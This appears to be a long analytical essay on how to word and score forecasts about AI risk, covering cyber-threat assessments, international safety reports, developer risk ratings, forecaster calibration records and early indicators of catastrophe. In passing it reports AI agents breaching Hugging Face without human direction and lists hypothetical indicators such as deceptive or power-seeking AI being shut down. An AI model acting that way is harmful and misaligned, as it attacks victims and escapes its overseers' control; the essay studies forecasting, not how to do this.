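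The claim still needs refining. "Days" could mean two or twelve, and a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 days would count as a reduction. Attackers exploit some flaws, called zero-days, before anyone announces them. The time from announcement to exploitation is then negative, and a few such cases could pull down an average. Researchers who detect attacks sooner will also record shorter times, even if attackers are no faster.

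The deadline also makes attacks look faster than they were. If a scorer looks at flaws disclosed during 2027 and stops on 31 December, they can only record a time to attack of 30 days or less for a flaw disclosed on 1 December, because slower attacks on it haven't happened yet.

A better version would be that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation by attackers will be at least a quarter shorter for flaws disclosed in 2027 than for those disclosed in 2024. It would cover only flaws that are listed in a named public catalogue and were first exploited within 90 days after disclosure. The scorer would wait until the end of March 2028, so that every flaw had its full 90 days. Whether AI caused the fall would be a separate claim.

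### Did a fully automated attack happen?

The NCSC judged in May 2025 that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported six months later came close, but people still made the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by AI in the real world. They thought the main obstacle was that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

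AI systems were quickly getting better at the parts of an attack that need technical skill. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. By July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test of whether AI agents could reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models completed ever longer cyber tasks alone. None of these results is an attack, however, and tests usually lack defenders who fight back. Then, in incidents during 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems did much or all of a real break-in without a person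 directing each step.

Whether any of this makes the forecast wrong depends on four of its terms.

| Term | Reading that makes the event more probable | Reading that makes it less probable |
|---|---|---|
| "Development" | Someone builds a system that could do it | Someone uses such a system on a real target |
| "Fully" | Nobody makes a decision while the software is breaking in | Nobody makes a decision from the choice of target to the use of the stolen data |
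| "Advanced" | The software finds and exploits a flaw by itself | The software gets past strong defences using flaws nobody knew about |
| "To 2027" | Up to the end of 2027 | Up to the end of 2026 |

Each of the four terms has two readings, so the forecast has sixteen versions. On the readings in the middle column, the event has arguably happened already, but the public evidence doesn't show that it has happened on those in the right-hand column. A 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, so a judge could change the agency's score more than fivefold just by choosing different readings.

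The agency next says that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which supports a strict reading of "fully". It makes this prediction without a probability word, which is hard to reconcile with a judgement that leaves a 25–35% chance of the opposite.

### Rewriting the claim

The row in the first section settled these questions by using only one reading. Another approach is to give each rival reading its own row, so that the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on how one disputed word is read.

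| Version | What has to happen by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Automated | Attackers launch software that breaks into a real organisation and steals data or does damage, with no human decision between the launch and the theft or damage |
| Automated and advanced | The same, and the software itself finds and uses a flaw for which no fix exists |
| Automated, advanced and against strong defences | The same, and the victim is a government department or an operator of critical infrastructure |
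| No human attacker | An AI agent breaks into a real organisation and steals data or does damage although nobody told it to attack |

All four versions can share the same rules. A "human decision" would be any instruction, approval or correction from the attackers, but not paying for servers beforehand. The evidence would be a published investigation by a national cyber agency, or by a company whose findings such an agency has endorsed. Three judges would decide by majority on 30 June 2028, using what had been published by then. The extra six months are needed because an attack in December 2027 might take that long to become public.

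The first three versions are nested, so their probabilities can't rise from one to the next. An analyst might give them 60%, 30% and 10%. The NCSC's "unlikely" would fit only the 30%, and a reader of the original sentence can't tell whether the agency meant that version. The fourth version is separate, because it doesn't require an attacker. The Hugging Face breach is the obvious candidate. Few people would have thought of writing such a row in May 2025, which is a good reason to add rows as events suggest them.

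### What the agency did with its earlier forecasts

The NCSC describes its 2025 assessment as building on the 2024 one, but its analysts didn't review their earlier forecasts. They wrote that AI will "continue" to make intrusions more effective, which treats part of the 2024 forecast as confirmed eight months before its deadline, and they gave no figures. The agency's newer judgement about AI-powered malware and critical infrastructure by 2028 is another forecast and doesn't show whether the earlier ones were right.

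The NCSC changed its mind between its two reports, but readers can see this only by comparing them. In 2024 it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, meaning tricks that get people to reveal passwords or open files. It thought that finding and exploiting software flaws would still depend on human experts in the near term. About fifteen months later, it thought AI's most significant contribution would "highly likely" come from finding and exploiting flaws. The later view has held up better, and the analysts deserve credit for changing their minds. But they didn't explain what evidence persuaded them, or whether they now thought the 2024 view had been wrong or merely out of date. A page listing the earlier forecasts, each marked "true", "false" or "can't tell", would have answered that with little extra work.

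### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its strength is that it gives reasons for its judgements. In a table of cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They list the observed trend, examples of attackers using AI, and why they think the two are connected beside each judgement. They think AI was probably less important than other causes for data theft and the development of new attacks. A reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute, which is seldom possible with the NCSC's assessments.

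That table gives no percentages for "likely" or "very likely", and the claims are about what caused past events. A contribution of any size would again make them true. They would be easier to test if they gave an amount, such as "at least a tenth of the rise in phishing", though someone would still have to estimate how much phishing there would have been without AI.

The statements about the future vary more in how easily they can be checked. One says it is "plausible" that, up to 2030, progress will slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This covers every possible outcome, so nothing that happens could show it to be wrong. Another says that if the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, systems will manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. This is much easier to check because the condition is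 measurable. However, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites more recent estimates in which the doubling time has fallen to under five months. If those estimates are right, the condition, read literally, has failed, and the forecast can't be scored even if systems manage several-day tasks early. Wording the condition as "at least this fast" would have avoided the problem.

The few forecasts with numbers are already useful. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath by 2030. The UN panel reports a best FrontierMath score of 88% in 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but progress was clearly faster than the experts expected.

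### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel doesn't define any likelihood or confidence terms in the report, and uses "likely", "may" and "could" in their ordinary English senses.

The panel lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including effects on jobs and how far AI could help people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons. The list works as a one-level rating that marks some subjects as weakly supported. But the panel calls them examples, so a reader can't assume everything else has strong support.

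The most serious warnings are the hardest to check. The panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no date or probability. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, says in a press release from the UN (2026) that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Like "cannot rule out", this is consistent with any probability above zero. The panel also describes how AI may develop in the "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term", ending with systems that improve themselves, but it doesn't define these terms in years.

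Even its most precise forecast has two versions. The forecast is the median from a survey about productivity growth in the United States, meaning growth in output that doesn't come from more workers or equipment. In the main text, AI is forecast to contribute about 1.2% a year by 2030, while in a footnote 1.2% is the total rate of growth. Official statistics could settle the footnote's version, but checking the main text's version requires an estimate of what growth would have been without AI, which is the same problem the NCSC has with attacks.

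The lack of a shared scale also makes it hard to follow a risk from one report to the next. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control. In July, the panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The panel may have been more worried, or it may have been describing the future while Bengio and colleagues described the present. If both reports had given a likelihood and a date, readers could have compared the two estimates.

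### Developers' ratings and thresholds

AI companies judge the risks of their own models and use those judgements to decide which safeguards each model gets. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra precautions against helping people make biological or chemical weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI treated two models as having "High" capability, although it admitted lacking "definitive evidence". Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show the model had reached a danger threshold. A Google DeepMind model set off an early warning.

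"Cannot rule out" makes sense as a rule for action, because the precautions apply unless testing rules out the risk. It doesn't give an estimate, but a company could add one: "We are applying the safeguards. We think there is a 15% chance that this model would double the share of novices who complete the task." A trial could test that estimate. Early trials of this kind mostly found small effects or none, but Bengio and colleagues cite a more recent one in which models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-in tasks.

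If a rating scale is undefined, readers can tell whether a risk rose or fell but not by how much. Between two system cards in 2026 (the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Without a range for either term, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

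The thresholds have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The best company scored 34% overall and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A measurable tolerance would be, for example, "at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that our model enables an attack that kills more than 1,000 people".

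The reviewers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They also scored what companies had written rather than what the companies had done, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, though outsiders have only the policy to check a decision against.

Some companies also compare their risks with those of their competitors. If every developer becomes less careful, a promise to be no riskier than the others gets easier to keep. The law may also discourage precision. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to pause "if appropriate" runs a much lower risk of being fined than one that promises to pause at a stated test score.

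### Why a report may do without a scale

The UN panel doesn't explain why it has no scale, but the way it worked suggests some reasons. Its members wrote the report in the three months after their first meeting, and they describe it as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Forty people can quickly agree on "may lead to" because it doesn't commit them to a particular probability. Choosing a figure would reveal their differences, as it did on Kent's board. The panel also has instructions to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and some members might worry that a figure such as 10% would sound like a demand for action.

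A better reason not to use one likelihood scale for every risk is that the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues have solid data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future systems they rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. A shared scale could make a guess look like a measurement. Some of the evidence is also unavailable. Work on biological weapons can be classified, and publishing a study of how much AI helps people make such weapons could break the law or give instructions to people who would misuse them.

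These are good arguments against printing a percentage beside every sentence, but they don't justify leaving out ratings of the evidence, which are meant for this situation. The IPCC also writes by consensus, and it can report "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a likelihood. The UN panel could have put those words beside each of its seven gaps. A panel whose members disagree can also collect private estimates and print the range. A sentence such as "Members' estimates ranged from 2% to 40%" doesn't commit any member to a number they reject, and it is more informative to a government than "may". The UN expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, so the members will have far more time than they had for this one.

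## How well calibrated have comparable judgements been?

Few published judgements about AI risk are clear enough to score, so readers can best decide how far to trust them by looking at the record of people who do similar work. That record is mixed. Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious, while NATO officials answering a survey were far too confident. Forecasters who made predictions about AI in the early 2020s mostly underestimated its progress.

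### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts worked in the unit where Barnes had introduced scores out of ten. Two experts from outside the unit researched what had happened. As a check, both judged the same fifty forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

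The reports contained 3,881 judgements, about 60% of which were unconditional forecasts. The researchers excluded a sixth of these because they used words such as "could", which were too vague to turn into a number, and a fifth of the rest because their outcomes were unclear. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

The analysts did very well. They put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while assigning the base rate to every event would have scored 0.24. If you picked at random one event that happened and one that didn't, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given the first a higher probability.

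Their calibration error was small and came mainly from underconfidence. The best-fitting correction changed a forecast of 75% to about 92% and one of 90% to about 99%. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to fit it, and they advise against other organisations copying it before those organisations have studied the record of their own forecasts.

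The record may be this good because the questions were easy. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, and countries rarely start wars in any given six months. People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. But when experts sorted the Canadian forecasts by difficulty, the median underconfidence was about 11 points on the harder ones and 4 on the easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

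The analysts did discriminate less well on harder questions, with a 91% chance of ranking a random pair correctly, compared with 97% on easier ones. Since 91% is still very high, even the harder questions may have been fairly easy by outside standards.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. The key judgements scored no worse than the rest, which suggests that the good results didn't come from easy, less important forecasts.

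The missing forecasts are a bigger worry for anyone applying these results to AI, where unclear outcomes are common. When the researchers put the unclear cases back in, counting each as a quarter, a half or three-quarters true, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. But this is a mild test, because a 90% forecast scores 0.16 if its outcome counts as half true and would score 0.81 if the event clearly hadn't happened.

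Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and knew the consequences of a mistake. In line with this, the analysts were more underconfident on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers.

### Officials from NATO countries and partners

Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found almost the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all studying at four military colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

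The officials were heavily overconfident across 63,130 answers. Only about 57% of the statements they gave a 90% chance were true. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

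They were also more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. To check that the choice of statements hadn't caused this, Friedman asked some people a question and others its reverse. For example, one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each pair should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%.

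This bias matters for a confidence table, which usually lists only one version of each claim. Whoever compiles the table could test for it by asking half of a panel for the chance that an attack will happen and the other half for the chance that it won't.

Using words instead of numbers made little difference. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, although that term starts at 95% on the current American scale. The officials were even more overconfident when forecasting than when judging the present, but the forecasting questions may have been harder. Some participants first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This was a real improvement, but still worse than always answering 50%.

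### Why the two records differ

The Canadian analysts often consulted other experts before managers reviewed their forecasts, whereas the officials answered a survey quickly and alone. Friedman treats his results as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis.

The Canadians also had more choice about what to forecast. An analyst who knew little about a subject could leave it out or use the word "could", and neither would hurt the main score. The officials had to respond to every statement, including those outside their field. Their poor average score suggests that the statements were hard, and hard questions usually produce overconfidence. Neither study had the same people do both tasks, so nobody can tell from them how much of the difference comes from review, the choice of questions or the people.

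Other records fall between these two. Friedman summarises studies by Nicholas Miller and by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, as well as the Good Judgment Project.

| Source of the judgements | Number scored | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, 2014 study | 1,514 | Underconfident |
| Canadian analysts, 2017 study | 2,013 | Underconfident |
| US estimates of nuclear proliferation (Miller) | 199 | Overconfident at first, more accurate later |
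| US analysts on various subjects (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | Overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Nearly a million | Moderately overconfident: "95%" came true about 85% of the time |
| NATO and partner officials | 63,130 | Heavily overconfident |

Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate the probability each report implied. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on their study, these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The reports' scores may therefore partly reflect the readers' opinions.

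A published government assessment of AI probably goes through a review more like the Canadian one. A survey such as MIT's, in which experts rated 24 kinds of risk, is more like the officials' task, although its experts could revise their answers. But even a carefully reviewed AI assessment covers newer and less familiar events than most of those the Canadians wrote about, so the Canadian analysts' excessive caution gives readers little reason to treat an AI agency's "likely" as 90%.

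### Does a confidence level predict anything?

These studies test likelihoods, so they can't show whether a separate confidence rating is useful. The closest check comes from medicine. An estimate that GRADE reviewers rate "high" should change little when new trials arrive, and one they rate "very low" should often change a lot. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this by reconstructing what reviewers would have seen at earlier dates.

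The researchers started with 50 sets of evidence from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Each set had more than eight trials and a "high" rating, and the researchers treated its final estimate as the truth. They then recreated earlier stages of the evidence, such as the first four or six trials. Thirteen professional reviewers rated 160 of these partial sets, two reviewers to a set, without seeing the final results.

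An early estimate counted as stable if it was close in size to the final one and its statistical significance hadn't changed. The researchers compared the share of stable estimates at each rating with the share that 208 experts had said they expected. These are the results for the top and bottom ratings, using the strictest of three definitions of "stable".

| Rating | Sets of evidence | Expected to be stable | Actually stable |
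|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% |
| Very low | 24 | At most 33% | 54% |

The experts expected a gap of at least 53 points between the two levels, but it was only 17. Estimates with moderate ratings were as stable as expected, and those with low ratings were more stable than expected. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable estimate, the stable one had the higher rating only 56–58% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, and the Canadian analysts scored 94% on the same kind of measure.

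The design explains some of this poor result. With only 17 "high" ratings, one set of evidence changes the share by about six percentage points. All the sets came from subjects where the evidence eventually became strong. This leaves out treatments for which it stayed weak or contradictory, where a low rating might have been a good warning. The early trials were also part of the final estimate, so the early and final estimates were likely to be similar.

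Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues suggest in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates* that the reviewers' ratings were generally too low. The reviewers also agreed only moderately with each other (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The "high" rating has done better when researchers updated real reviews. Among 150 Cochrane reviews that later gained new data, 27 of the 29 rated "high" (93%) kept the same direction of effect and statistical significance, compared with 76% of those rated "moderate", 65% of those rated "low" and 75% of those rated "very low". Results rated "high" were therefore more likely to last, but the distinctions among the three lower ratings were almost no help in predicting which results would.

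Hardly any AI risk forecast would earn a "high" rating, so most entries in a confidence table would get one of the levels that did badly in these tests. Until someone compares how much entries at each level change, readers shouldn't assume that a forecast rated "moderate" is more stable than one rated "low". The written reasons for a rating are probably more useful than the rating itself, because readers can check them.

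### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI tests.

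| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But the same advances in language models probably affected all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

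The experts' advantage also disappeared over the full set of questions, where they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On two climate technologies, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Experts in a technology may simply expect faster progress than outsiders do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen.

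Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions didn't show which group to believe, because its correlations with their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

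One possible reason is that 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak connection. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a larger tournament with 743 participants and 199 events. Forecasting skill there was surprisingly consistent over time, though all the events fell within two years.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on tests such as MATH. The crowd forecast on Metaculus and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

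A survey about 2025 had better results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast the best scores AI models would reach on five tests by the end of the year.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
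| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was on cyber security, where some participants hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

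The participants were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later forecast about as well, so short timelines alone don't explain the result. One-year forecasts are also easier than the three-year forecasts in the persuasion tournament.

Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts on AI progress. The panel's median forecast for one coding benchmark was 14%, and a model later scored 33%. However, the two figures may cover different sets of problems, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

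### AI 2027 and grading one's own forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published early in 2026, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that speed, a year's worth of forecast progress takes about eighteen months. The group later said the figure was "more like 75%".

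Even the first figure depended on how the graders averaged the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the graders grouped the predictions into categories and gave each category equal weight. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason is sensible, and they chose the less flattering figure, but choosing the method before the results were in would have left less room for doubt.

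They also had to decide which forecast to grade. Progress in the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the group's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the graph would reasonably use the lower figure.

An outside grader can judge a forecast more generously than the people who made it. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, used a best score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* used a score of 82% from late September and called the forecast "remarkably close". The two assessments also give different August scores for the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, so a fair test needs to specify the source of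 the score as well as the date.

The written predictions are harder to grade. The scenario predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots threatened or abused users without prompting. Then xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The graders listed this as a possible counterexample but were unsure how much it counted, because users had prompted part of the behaviour. They also admitted that one of their correct predictions was already true when they published it.

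Grading one's own forecasts can still be useful. Forecasters know what they meant, and the AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet so that others could check its figures. But the grading can't show whether the group was well calibrated, because a scenario describes only one path and gives no probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

Outside graders also struggle to grade claims that are vague or whose deadlines haven't passed. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from an essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. It also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend a grade after the facts have changed.

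### Forecasts of harm

Almost all the AI forecasts scored so far are about what models can do. The survey on 2025 included questions more closely related to harm, about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise for cyber security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

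Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three results are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A higher rating also means only that OpenAI thought a model could help someone cause harm, so the company can raise it without any attack having happened. Epoch AI thinks the main mistake on weapons was to underestimate how much models could help people without expert training.

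The same survey shows that people can forecast test results well and still misjudge AI's effects on the world. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. These errors went in opposite directions, so raising or lowering all the forecasts would not have fixed both. Epoch AI suggests that participants had less good data on real-world effects than on test scores, and recommends collecting more.

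The persuasion tournament covered some dangerous events, but rare events that don't happen are a weak test of skill. If two people give an attack chances of 1% and 5% and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, although one forecast is five times the other. The tournament's next large set of results is due in 2030, but the AI questions the Forecasting Research Institute highlights from that set are about progress, spending and employment.

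Based on these records, the compiler of a confidence table should compare a forecast of AI test scores with the recent trend and ask for a good reason if the forecast is much lower. The records don't justify raising or lowering an estimate of harm, because a model's score on a cyber security test may double without the number of attacks doubling.

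## How can claims be tested that will not be settled for decades?

The forecasts scored so far covered periods of a few weeks to a few years. The most serious claims about AI concern what will happen by 2050 or 2100, and a good record of forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show who is right about those. Nobody can score such claims yet, but researchers can check parts of the reasoning behind them.

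### Why waiting doesn't work

Most people who give a probability for 2100 will not live to see the result, so the prospect of being proved wrong gives them little reason to work harder on their forecasts now. The result might not settle much either. Reaching the end of the century without an AI catastrophe would favour the sceptical group's 0.1% in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* over the worried group's 25% by only 1.3 to one. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by 250 to one, but there might be nobody left to record it. The groups may also disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

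Probabilities given to rare events are hard to check even when the deadline is close. Suppose none of 20 independent risks occurs. The chance of that is 0.82 if each had a 1% probability and 0.36 if each had 5%, so the result favours the lower figure by only about 2.3 to one. A single disaster among the 20 would favour the higher figure by the same ratio. A scorer would need 73 independent risks without a disaster to favour 1% over 5% by 20 to one. Favouring 0.1% over 1% as strongly would take about 330, and nobody has a list of that many independent AI catastrophes.

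Other forecasts depend on a condition that may never be met, such as a new law. If forecasters give one forecast with the law and one without, only one can ever be scored, and the difference between them may not show the law's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are most likely to order masks when many people are dying. They suggest asking instead about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged.

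A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a disaster at 20% if nobody acts and 2% if the government adds a safeguard, and thinks the government has a 10% chance of acting unprompted. The overall probability is 18.2%. If publishing that figure raises the chance of action to 80%, the probability falls to 5.6%. Someone scoring many such warnings would conclude that the agency's estimates were about three times too high, even though the warnings had reduced the risk. The agency can avoid this by defining the safeguard and publishing the 20% and the 2% separately, so that cases where the government adds the safeguard are scored only against the 2%.

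### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event with a nearby deadline whose outcome should change the long-run estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change this probability and said what it would become if the events happened.

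The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried experts rated a shortlist. On average, the superforecasters started from a 0.25% chance of extinction and the experts from 17%. The table gives each group's average probability for five of the events, and the average factor by which each event, if it happened, would multiply a person's estimate of extinction.

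| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16%, × 13 | 37%, × 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 32%, × 3.2 | 66%, × 1.1 |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 39%, × 1.9 | 25%, × 0.8 |
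| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 38%, × 2.4 | 54%, × 1.4 |
| By 2070, no general AI exists that tests and experts judge to be aligned (to act as people intend) | 34%, × 0.8 | 46%, × 1.5 |

The factor of 13 in the first row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the other seven would not have changed their estimates. A forecaster's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to today's estimate. So if 2030 passes without the event, which is the more likely result, the first forecaster's estimate should fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%, and anyone can check in 2031 whether it did.

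Two of the events would move the groups in opposite directions. In the last row, the superforecasters may have reasoned that a world with no aligned general AI by 2070 probably has no general AI at all, and so is safer. An event like this can't serve as a warning sign for both groups, but it does show how they differ.

Even good indicators are expected to remove little of the uncertainty about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by how much of that uncertainty its answer should remove on average, so questions about dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen score low. The superforecasters' best question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the response would be ineffective. They expected the answer to remove about 6% of their uncertainty. The study's questions that resolve by 2030 were still nine times as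 informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

Only four to six experts answered each question, and these figures weren't stable. Within a year, two of the superforecasters had raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, although no indicator had reached its deadline. Those two changes were the main reason the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%.

The choice of indicators can also favour one side. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive but would change their estimates if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. Questions about alignment and alignment research mattered most to the worried group. A table needs indicators of both kinds. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently,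 so a shared list of questions may still miss what divides them.

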